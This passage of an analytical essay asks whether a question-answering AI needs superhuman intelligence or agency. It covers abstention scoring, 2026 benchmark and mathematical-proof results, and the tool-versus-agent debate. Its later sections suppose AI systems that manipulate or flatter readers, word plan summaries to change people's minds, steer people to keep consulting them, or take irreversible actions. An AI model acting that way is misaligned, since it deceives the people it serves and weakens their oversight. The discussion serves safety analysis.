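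The target t equals L/(B + L), the point at which an unchecked answer becomes better than none. If a correct "yes" is worth £30 to the person who asks about the train, and a wrong one costs them £90 for a hotel, the target is 90/120 = 0.75. The machine should say "yes" only when it estimates a more than 75% chance that the answer is right.

When a test states a confidence target, the best policy for any target is to answer when confidence is above it and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The model does not have to state a probability, so users don't get replies such as "I'm 1/365 certain". Testers can check for behavioural calibration by changing the target and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers.

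The same approach may work outside tests. *I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs into the prompt of an existing model, so a user who cannot retrain the model can still tell it how bad a mistake would be.

A plain instruction can greatly reduce false answers. In a small trial on 50 items, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that telling models to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated false answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. However, both models also abstained on 10% of the items they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave false answers 6% of the time.

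A model that is cautious in this way answers fewer questions. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measures this loss as coverage, the share of questions that a model answers. As a model abstains more, the questions it still answers tend to be the easier ones, so its error rate falls too. Comparing two models' error rates is therefore misleading unless their coverage is about the same.

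Search reduces errors but does not remove the incentive to guess. If a search for tonight's timetable finds nothing, grading answers only as right or wrong still favours making up a departure time over admitting that the search failed.

### Accuracy and abstention in 2026

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, released AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and abstaining earns 0, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, and all but three models were wrong more often than right.

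The top score in Artificial Analysis' results rose from 33 in April 2026 to 44 by September. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy and released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The published figures are enough to work out roughly how three of the models got their scores.

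| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October questions) | 59% | 5% | 36% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October questions) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 (April, older questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |

Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers of any model on the October list and would be nine points ahead of Carbon under right-or-wrong grading, but Carbon wins because it gives far fewer wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 44 and Fable about 2, assuming each model attempted the same questions as it does now. Fable might abstain more if its instructions stated the penalty.

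GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the April list but came third because it nearly always gave a wrong answer when it did not have the right one. Artificial Analysis measures this with the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model did not get right. Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of about 69%, although only roughly a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

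A low hallucination rate does not guarantee a useful machine either, because a machine that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the October list, at 4%, but it is not among the top three by score, so it cannot have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly.

Models do not seem to have memorised Artificial Analysis's published questions. Across 86 models, the average score on the public questions was only 0.2 points lower than on the private ones. The test measures recall, rough calibration and abstention, but its questions are clear and have definite answers, so it is weak evidence of how well a model interprets a vague request or chooses a helpful reply. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are weaker evidence about abstention, because that test gives no credit for "I don't know".

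### Which capabilities need human-level ability?

A station clerk of ordinary intelligence can answer the train question well, so none of these capabilities has to be superhuman for questions of this kind. Three of them seem to require something like the clerk's general understanding: working out what the asker wants, drawing inferences on any subject, and choosing the most helpful of several true answers. Each depends on open-ended knowledge of people and their circumstances. Designers can avoid that requirement only by leaving these tasks to the user, as a journey planner does.

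Keeping knowledge current depends mostly on reliability. A departure board has no intelligence, yet it gives more current information about tonight's trains than any language model without a live connection. A general machine has to cover more subjects than any one clerk could, but a good library also covers more than a clerk could, without being intelligent.

Calibration requires little ability. If 70% of the people who ask at a given hour whether they will catch their train do catch it, a machine that answers "70%" to all of them is perfectly calibrated. But that answer doesn't help someone who has two minutes left and lives a mile from the station. Telling that person apart from the others takes inference, and for unusual questions there may be no past record from which to calculate a percentage.

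Once a machine has a usable measure of confidence, it needs only a threshold to decide when to abstain, and ordinary code in the scaffold can apply it. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' September list, at 1%. This shows that a weak model can refrain from giving false answers, but it doesn't show that the model could answer many questions correctly.

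A machine can detect some gaps in its knowledge with fixed rules, such as requiring a live source for any question about today or asking for a location when the user has given none. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* reports that, in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, signs of doubt in a model's own behaviour were about as good a guide to when it should abstain as a set of questions with known answers. Gaps that nobody predicted are harder to detect. To suspect that a strike might have stopped the trains, a machine has to understand enough about railways to know that strikes happen and that its timetable would not show one.

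## Does answering any question require superhuman intelligence?

A station clerk can answer a question about the last train to Leeds. But the thesis that a modest machine could answer any question also covers questions that only a few specialists can answer, questions that no one has answered yet, and questions that no machine could answer, however intelligent.

### Questions no machine can answer

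In 1936 Alan Turing showed that there is no general method for answering some kinds of precise yes-or-no questions. The standard example today is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever.

Suppose a program, H, could always correctly answer whether a given program would eventually stop on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D loops forever if H answers that the program would stop, and stops if H answers that it would run forever. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers about it. H is wrong either way, so no program can always answer this question correctly.

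The halting problem matters outside programming because many open questions in mathematics are equivalent to asking whether some program halts. For example, a short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program stops only if the conjecture is false. Turing proved that no machine can correctly predict, for every program, whether it halts, but this does not show that the Goldbach question is unanswerable. A machine could still be right about many programs and abstain on the rest. A more intelligent machine could abstain less often, but it would make mistakes if it never abstained.

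Other questions have a known method that would take too long. A computer could in principle determine whether White can always win at chess by working backwards through every position. There are roughly 10^44 legal positions, so a machine that processed a billion billion per second would need about three billion billion years, more than 200 million times the age of the universe.

Intelligence helps more here, because a cleverer method might avoid most of the work, and nobody can be sure in advance which shortcuts exist. Computer scientists long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly that the time needed to solve a certain standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, though Genewein and colleagues still call it a "candidate" refutation.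 They also point out that such limits usually concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well; chess programs, for example, beat every human without having solved chess.

Missing evidence also limits which questions a machine can answer. There is a true answer to what the builders of Stonehenge called it, but they left no writing. Superhuman intelligence could learn more from the surviving evidence, but only up to a point. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a theoretical ideal of machine intelligence that no real computer could fully run. Its method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes possible on average over all computable environments, but that minimum need not be zero. Questions about organisms or economies may also require experiments that take years and that no simulation can replace.

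No machine can answer literally every question, so the demand for one that can is no reason to prefer a superhuman machine. But these limits are a poor guide to particular scientific questions. Genewein and colleagues caution that they do not easily show whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A question can also lack a correct answer because giving the answer alters the facts. Suppose a bank's customers ask a trusted machine for the probability that the bank will fail this month. If the machine publishes a high figure, customers withdraw their money and the bank becomes more likely to fail. Let p be the published probability and f(p) the true probability once customers have read it. The forecast is right only if

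p = f(p).

Suppose the bank has a 2% chance of failing if customers stay calm, and they stay calm as long as the forecast is 10% or lower. Above 10%, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 1.8 points to the true risk. At a forecast of 60%, everyone who can withdraw has done so, and the risk levels off at 92%.

| Published forecast, p | True probability, f(p) | Is the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
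| 2% | 2% | Yes |
| 10% | 2% | No, too high |
| 20% | 20% | Yes |
| 40% | 56% | No, too low |
| 60% | 92% | No, too low |
| 92% | 92% | Yes |

Three forecasts would be accurate if published. If the machine publishes 2%, the bank almost certainly survives, and if it publishes 92%, the bank almost certainly fails, yet the machine would be perfectly calibrated either way. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which forecast it should give. The customers would prefer 2%, but a machine that chose it for that reason would be choosing between outcomes, which is more than they asked it to do.

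Now suppose a different bank has a 40% chance of failing if nobody intervenes. Its customers don't react to forecasts, but the regulator guarantees all deposits if the published figure is 30% or more. Any forecast below 30% is too low, because without the guarantee the true risk is 40%. If the forecast is 30% or more, the guarantee cuts the true risk to 1%, so the forecast is too high. No value of p satisfies p = f(p), so no amount of intelligence would make the published forecast accurate.

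No right answer exists because the regulator's response jumps at 30%. If the response grew gradually with the forecast, there would be a right answer. The true probability cannot be below 0% when the forecast is 0%, or above 100% when the forecast is 100%, so if it changes without jumps, it must equal the forecast at some point from 0% to 100%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used similar reasoning in 1954 to show that correct public predictions are possible even when people react to them.

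Even with the jump, the machine can help by answering a slightly different question. It can answer that the risk is 40% without a guarantee and 1% with one, which is true whatever the regulator does next. The regulator then learns how the outcome depends on the response, which is probably what they needed to know.

Some requests for advice fail for the related reason that the machine can't control who acts on its answer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that tries to help a defender without helping an attacker, but has to give both the same advice. In one example, a treasure lies in one of two places, and each player picks a place to search. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and if both find it they get ½ each. With no advice, each player gets ½ on average. If only the defender learns where the treasure is, the defender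 gets ¾ on average. If both learn it, each gets ½, the same as with no advice.

The machine in this example already knows where the treasure is, so knowing more wouldn't help it. Better judgement of people might help, because a machine that could tell defenders from attackers wouldn't have to advise both. Mattsson and colleagues also found games in which revealing part of the truth helps the defender but not the attacker, so the impossibility doesn't apply to every conflict.

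### A machine as good as the best expert in every field

Most questions people pay to have answered are ones some specialist could answer. To see how intelligent a machine must be to answer all of them, suppose there are 1,000 fields of knowledge, each with one leading expert, and nobody leads more than two. A machine that equals the leading expert in every field is then ahead of any given person in at least 998 fields and behind in none, even though it doesn't surpass the leading expert in any field.

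Morris and colleagues define a superhuman system as one that outperforms every human at a task, so this machine is superhuman at nothing. Its overall rating would be "exceptional", one level lower. Yet no person who ever lived could have replaced it. The modest reading of the thesis therefore needs a machine that can do far more kinds of tasks than any human, but none of them better than the best human.

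Broad knowledge can produce new answers as well as old ones, because some questions require knowledge of two fields. The 1,000 fields form 499,500 pairs, and one person leads both fields in at most 500 of them. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of published medical papers that no specialist had put together. One group described the effects of fish oil on the blood. The other, which hardly ever cited the first, described blood abnormalities in Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with the syndrome.

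General language models are good at finding existing answers. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, did not know about. The mistaken claim embarrassed OpenAI, but the search was useful and did not require the ability to solve an open problem.

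A separate machine for each field would not do as well as one machine for all of them. Sarma and Hay imagine "physics oracles", "cell biology oracles" and "ethics oracles" alongside their mathematical ones. Someone with access to all of these would still have to notice that a question about fingers might have an answer in the literature on fish.

Whether the expert-level machine counts as superintelligent also depends on how fast it runs and how many copies there are. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms:

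- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a mind that runs ten thousand times as fast as a person's and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance, over many general fields, far exceeds anything that exists today.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, perhaps as humans are compared with other animals.

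A machine that only equals the best experts lacks the quality form of superintelligence, but its owner could come close to the other two forms by buying more computers. Genewein and colleagues note that extra hardware can speed up a program's processing, and that anyone who has the program can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a budget that pays for one copy today would pay for 1,024 in five years.

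This makes it hard to build an expert-level machine and keep it at that level. A thousand copies working together for a week could answer questions that would take the best human expert years, even if no copy were smarter than the expert. But the copies might not cooperate well, or they might all get stuck at the same point. A thousand competent chess players who confer would not necessarily beat a grandmaster. Bostrom thinks that some problems may need quality superintelligence, but that any of the three forms could eventually create the other two.

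The owner could also choose not to buy the hardware. An ordinary user who wants a second opinion on a contract needs one copy for a few minutes. A machine with expert knowledge across fields is enough for this, and one that is only competent in each field may be too.

### Questions that have defeated everyone

On the ambitious reading, "any question" includes questions that no living expert can answer. A machine that could answer them in every field would have superhuman general intelligence by definition. A supporter who reads the thesis this way therefore has to give it up. The interesting disputes are about how much such a machine would have to contain and whether machines that learn from human writing could ever answer these questions.

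Yudkowsky made the best-known point about the first dispute in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He imagined an Oracle that anyone could ask "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" If its answers are always correct, it must be able to work out what the right thing is and how to write a program that does it. Yudkowsky wanted to solve these problems to build Friendly AI (FAI), meaning AI whose goals fit human values. He therefore called such an Oracle "FAI-complete", by analogy with "AI-complete". In his view, people who propose an Oracle to avoid the problem of human values have only moved that problem inside the Oracle.

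The argument depends on the machine being able to answer this particular question. It doesn't apply to an Oracle that replies "I don't know" or to one that only predicts protein structures. People can also build a machine that finds a solution they don't already have. Companies have built models that prove theorems none of their staff had proved, as the mathematical results below show.

Yudkowsky's point holds up better for ethics than for mathematics, because people can check a proposed proof against fixed rules but have no such rules for checking a proposed definition of the right thing. The builders of his imaginary Oracle would have to make it aim at correct answers to moral questions, rather than answers that people merely find convincing. To do that, they would need to know a good deal about what makes such answers correct.

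The other dispute is over whether language models can become much more capable than the people whose text they first learn to predict. Yudkowsky argued in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023) that this training doesn't limit them to human ability, because working out which text a writer produced can be much harder than producing one.

His clearest example is a list whose lines each give the product of two prime numbers, then the primes. Whoever wrote "3233, 53, 61" only had to multiply 53 by 61. To predict the line from left to right, a model has to factor 3233, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing what happened in their experiment, but a model that predicts the section perfectly would have to know what the experiment would show.

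Yudkowsky accepted that actual models would not learn to factor enormous numbers. His argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show that training will take a model past it. Text contains many patterns that are easier to learn, and a model can predict very well on average while failing on every hard line of the list.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to Yudkowsky's claim that a model's training task is harder than being a human. The brain also faces a prediction problem that it can never solve perfectly, since it has to work out the state of the world from the light that reaches the eyes. Yet this has not given humans unlimited intelligence. The difficulty of a task in principle is therefore a poor guide to how intelligent a system will become by practising it.

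Recent results don't settle the matter either, because today's models learn from more than prediction. Developers also reward them for correct solutions, which can lead a model to discover a method that nobody has written down. If such a model outperformed every mathematician, that would show that a machine that starts from human text can exceed human ability, but not that it could do so through prediction alone.

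### What machines proved in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether machines can answer questions that people have failed to answer, because its open problems are on record and a proof is either valid or not. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI's models had mastered the company's existing mathematical tests by 2026, and the company began giving them open problems instead.

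On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check each step.

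On 6 October, OpenAI followed with a much larger release of 722 manuscripts that describe full or partial solutions to 372 problems or groups of problems. OpenAI said the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more.

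On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, two organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

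| Result | Announced | Latest reported state of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Checked in Lean, but the Lean proof differs from the one in the written paper |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | About 42% of the main results formalised in Lean; three manuscripts withdrawn |
| Kakeya conjecture; disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | Published for experts to examine |
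| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem (OpenAI) | 26 October | 1,147-page proof withheld while a committee of physicists reviews it |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Statement and proof certified in Lean |

The 722 manuscripts are the hardest to judge. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of them to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half. One prominent result is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. By late November nobody had checked the proof, and the number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone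 understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

OpenAI's model claimed to prove one result in the collection, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is stronger and rules out any with real part above 1/2. Since Alpöge's proof is correct, the model's result is true, even if its own argument turns out to be faulty.

The release is also evidence of how much the model could not do. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. These figures are not enough to calculate a success rate, because one group of results may cover several problems and OpenAI left out minor successes.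 Still, the model often failed at mathematics, its strongest subject, so even there it was far from able to answer every question.

The Riemann proof is the strongest single result, but Claude did not produce it alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes Alpöge's method as an adaptation of a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Alpöge found that a long chain of mathematical transformations could replace a technique that does not work with whole numbers, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it contributed.

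It is therefore uncertain whether Claude could have started from the question alone. Unaided humans might also have been able to solve the problem. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a draft proof of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Masullo says the draft still has many problems.

Whether a machine has answered a question can also depend on which question people meant. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true and wanted to know why. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Others may learn more from it with more time to study it.

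### Narrow ability or a step towards the general kind?

Superhuman ability in mathematics could be as narrow as AlphaFold's ability to predict protein structures. The mathematician Kit Yates thinks AI has now overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult mental endeavour. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which astonished Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it in 2016. But AlphaGo could play only Go, so it is a poor precedent for expecting general superintelligence to follow.

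Claude is a general system. People use Claude models to write letters and software, and the version that helped with the Riemann hypothesis belongs to the same family. This makes the result more significant than another success by a specialised program, because a general system has reached a superhuman level in one subject. But a general system's abilities can still be very uneven. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

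In a comment that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky predicts that the methods will carry over to a large but limited set of tasks, making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". This alarms him because he thinks improving AI is one of those tasks. If it is, a company could use narrow superhuman ability in testable subjects to build a machine with general superhuman ability.

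Other recent achievements fit his prediction fairly well. Besides the mathematical proofs, Genewein and colleagues mention faster methods of multiplying matrices and nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found and confirmed in the Linux operating system. A computer can test whether each of these results works, so a developer can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the successful ones without a person judging any of them.

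Many of the questions that people put to an Oracle cannot be settled by running a program, such as whether to accept a job abroad, how a court will read an ambiguous clause, or which of two school policies will do more good in ten years. Skill at mathematics may help with parts of these questions, such as salary calculations, but we don't know how much it helps with the rest. If models trained mainly on testable problems began to outperform the people with the best judgment on questions like these, whose outcomes only became known later, that would be much better evidence of general ability than solving another Millennium problem.

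## Does finding answers require goals, planning or action?

The third thesis is that a machine could answer questions without goals of its own. Critics reply that finding answers to hard questions requires agency. "Agency" can mean at least three things, and a machine may need one without the others.

### Search, inquiry and preference

If a doctor asks a machine why a patient has a fever, the machine may compare hundreds of possible causes with the patient's record before it names one. This search can take place entirely inside the computer. A chess program searches the same way when it looks ahead through possible moves.

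The machine may also choose what information to gather, which we can call "inquiry". It may look up recent cases, ask for a blood test, and pick the next test based on the last result.

Finally, the machine may prefer some states of the world to others and choose its answers for their effects. Only this kind of preference makes it an agent. If it prefers that the patient recover, it might exaggerate the danger to make a careless doctor pay attention, and if it prefers that doctors rate it highly, it might name the cause they already suspect.

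Search, inquiry and preferences about the world can occur separately. A chess program searches without inquiry. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, a very simple preference about the world, without searching. Inquiry usually involves a little action, such as sending a request to a server or drawing blood for a test, but a machine can take such steps by a fixed rule without preferring any outcome. Because the word "goal" can describe all three, people can easily switch from one meaning to another during an argument.

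### The argument from small targets

Yudkowsky's argument in *Dreams of Friendliness* has five steps:

1. Nearly all possible outputs are wrong, so right answers are a very small target.
2. A machine that keeps hitting a small target does not do so by chance. Something has to optimise, which means steering the output towards the target.
3. For very hard questions, the machine has to do much of this itself. It has to plan how to acquire knowledge, extract what matters from its data, pick out the answer, and improve its own program.
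4. The machine therefore needs a goal of answering questions, which leads to subgoals such as finding efficient methods and acquiring information.
5. A powerful optimiser that does not share human values is dangerous, even if it only "wants to answer questions".

The first two steps are sound. There are about 10^143 ways to type 100 characters using 26 letters and a space, and hardly any of them answer a given question. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who answers "7:30" when asked the time does not notice any goal, but relies on a brain shaped by evolution and a watch they earned the money to buy.

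The watch also shows that the optimising can happen earlier and somewhere else. A pocket calculator that multiplies two ten-digit numbers can pick the right answer from about 10^20 candidates because engineers worked out the method in advance. A language model similarly acquires much of its method during training. Yudkowsky's third step still holds for questions nobody has answered, because a machine can't retrieve a proof that nobody has found and has to search for one.

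The fourth step moves from search to inquiry. Some questions require new facts, but a machine that looks for a proof from given axioms already has everything it needs. The fifth step moves to preference. The phrase "a goal of answering questions" hides this change because it can describe either a machine that looks for the answer to whatever question it receives or one that prefers a world with many answered questions. The second machine might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions, as Yudkowsky imagines, but the first four steps give no reason to expect such a machine.

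A comment on *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a machine that searches intensively for mathematical proofs. It receives axioms and a statement to prove or disprove, and scores 1/T if it finds the answer in time T. It can write and run any program in a simulated computer, and returns to its starting state after each problem. This machine has a goal and may improve its own methods, but it has no information about people or the Earth, so it has little to form preferences about. Another commenter replied that such a machine would be limited to abstract mathematics. Knowledge of physics would make it far more useful, and knowledge of people could make it dangerous.

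Yudkowsky also considers an Oracle whose goal is to affect the world only through its answers. He points out that the Oracle can't meet this goal, since even a spinning hard drive slightly moves the objects around it. But this is a problem with writing a safe preference, so it does not show that a machine needs a preference.

### The route planner and its critics

Karnofsky replied, in a 2012 critique reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that ordinary software already optimises without wanting anything. Google Maps picks a good route out of an enormous number. A utility function could describe its choices, as it could any set of choices, but the program is not trying to maximise anything in the world and has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky therefore accepted that such a program searches but denied that searching implies having preferences, and he considered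 it a category error to describe the program as "wanting" something.

He also said that if a tool's fixed data are not enough, it can display what else to collect and why, and a person can decide whether to collect it. Designers might allow the tool a few safe actions, such as querying a particular database, and stop having people review its other requests only after long experience showed that those requests were harmless. He thought that people could also improve a tool by running it through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement.

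The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is that he infers what goes on inside the program from what it does with its results. Engineers wrote the code that scores routes, so they can check that it contains no preference about drivers. Karnofsky expected intelligence in general to work in separate steps, with a program listing options and scoring them before anything is carried out, though he was "not highly confident" of this. In a language model, the corresponding steps come from training rather than from code that someone wrote. Even a model that only displays text could select that text for its effect on the reader.

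Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky in June 2012 in "Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'". He treated Karnofsky's tool as an Oracle that makes plans, and focused on the instruction to summarise the results for a person. Summarising is easy for a route planner because a route is simple and the designers know in advance that drivers care about time and distance. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences. The program would have to select which ones to report, and selecting well would require information about what people care about.

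Armstrong makes a similar point with the example of someone who asks a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering and gets a list of plans that includes killing everyone. The person can reject that plan if its description is honest. But a real plan might begin with funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, so the person would have to rely entirely on the summary. If the rule were that a good summary is one people in the future would agree was good, the highest-scoring plan might be one that changed people's minds by force. Armstrong concludes that the rule for summaries takes the place of the utility function Karnofsky wanted to avoid. He also thinks the tool would favour plans that kept people coming back for advice, because using a superintelligent machine is a good way to achieve almost anything.

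Both replies show that a useful adviser needs to know about human values, but not that it needs values of its own, since a historian can know what the Aztecs cared about without caring about it. A commenter on Armstrong's essay identified when a preference does appear. The tool ranks plans by how much of some quantity P they would produce. If P measures only how well a bridge would stand once people built it, the tool is assessing bridges. But if P also counts how people will react to reading the plan, the tool selects wording for its effect on them, and a misleading description can score higher than an honest one. Armstrong's worst cases all involve this second kind of P.

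So a designer can avoid those cases by keeping the reader's reaction out of the score. This is hard when the score comes from readers, as it does when companies train chatbots on the answers people approve of.

### Why agents might learn better and sell better

The independent writer Gwern Branwen accepts that tool AIs are possible but argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they would lose to agents in two ways.

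One reason to let machines act, rather than only answer, is economic. A driver would rather be taken to the destination than given directions. People also slow machines down. If human review takes half the time of each trade, better software can never make a trading firm more than twice as fast. Eventually people may add nothing but mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the person at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human errors as trivial as a misplaced click increasingly decided games.

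This argument explains why companies sell agents, but it does not show that a machine needs agency to find answers. Google Maps and a self-driving car may find the same route, even though only the car acts on it.

The other argument, about intelligence, is Branwen's claim that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to do nothing except communicate, and that it will do better whenever some other action helps. He admits that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The argument also compares only the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Having more options does not guarantee that a real agent will do better, because it may waste effort on useless actions or break something.

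His examples are more persuasive. Some concern search, such as attention, which lets a neural network concentrate its computation on the most relevant parts of its input. Others concern training, where a system may learn faster if it chooses which examples to train on next. Still others concern inquiry, such as a medical trial that stops early once the results are clear.

Inquiry can find an answer with far fewer tests. Suppose a program worked a thousand versions ago and fails now, and someone wants to know which version introduced the fault. A machine that chooses each test after seeing the last result can try the middle version, discard half of the possibilities, and repeat, finding the fault in 10 tests. A machine that has to list all its tests in advance needs 999, because the fault could lie between any two neighbouring versions. But the rule "test the middle version" involves no preference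 about the world. The machine could even work in Karnofsky's way, naming each test for a person to carry out.

When Branwen writes that "everything is a decision problem", he groups decisions that aim at a correct answer, such as which version to test, with decisions that aim at a particular state of the world, such as how to route a city's traffic. He blurs this difference deliberately because he thinks there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its surroundings. Google Maps, for example, changes the traffic it predicts, since thousands of drivers follow its advice. But a program can affect traffic without choosing its routes for the sake of that effect.

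### A formal account of agentic oracles

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) separates some of these capabilities mathematically. It starts with an ordinary program that sends questions to an oracle. An oracle is "stationary" if it draws its reply to a given question from the same probability distribution every time. A stationary oracle may still consult several models or retrieve documents by a fixed procedure.

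Wang calls an oracle agentic if it has at least one of two further capabilities. The first is autonomous goal-directed control, in which the oracle breaks up the task, writes questions for itself, evaluates the results, revises its plan and decides when to stop. The second is read-only or read-write access to an environment, such as files, a database or the web. Under this definition, a machine that thinks for a long time in isolation and a simple program that reads a database are both agentic.

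Goal-directed control corresponds mainly to search, and read-only access makes inquiry possible. Neither amounts to a preference about the world, because the oracle's goal comes with the question and need not persist after the answer. If the oracle keeps notes between calls, it may answer the same question differently on different days, but this change in memory does not amount to a preference either.

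Wang finds that an agentic oracle can do the same work more efficiently than a stationary one with the same knowledge, because it can keep intermediate results instead of receiving them again with each question. This supports Branwen's claim about efficiency and holds even when the oracle has no access to an environment.

Read-write access adds a danger that Wang calls goal loss. Another question can usually make up for a wrong answer from a stationary oracle, but a wrong action may make the task impossible, as when a program deletes the only copy of a file it needs. Suppose a task requires 20 actions and each has a 1% chance of causing irreversible damage. The chance of completing all 20 without such damage is 0.99^20, or about 82%, and asking more questions cannot raise it if every route to the goal carries the same risk. A machine that can only read avoids this risk on questions that don't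 require such actions.

### The same model with and without help

Comparing the same model's scores under different conditions gives a rough measure of how much search and inquiry contribute. The table shows results, rounded to whole percentages, that Anthropic and Google published when they released the models. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

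| Model and release date | Test | What the model gained | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | AIME 2024 | Extended reasoning | 23% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Extended reasoning | 68% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | Web search and running code | 38% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam | Tools, including web search | 40% | 53% |
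| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam | Web search and running code | 44% | 51% |

Extended reasoning lets a model search for an answer by writing out a long chain of working before it responds. This has improved results greatly in competition mathematics and less in science, where knowing the relevant fact often matters more. Forbidding it would make a model much less capable and only slightly safer, since the working can stay inside the computer.

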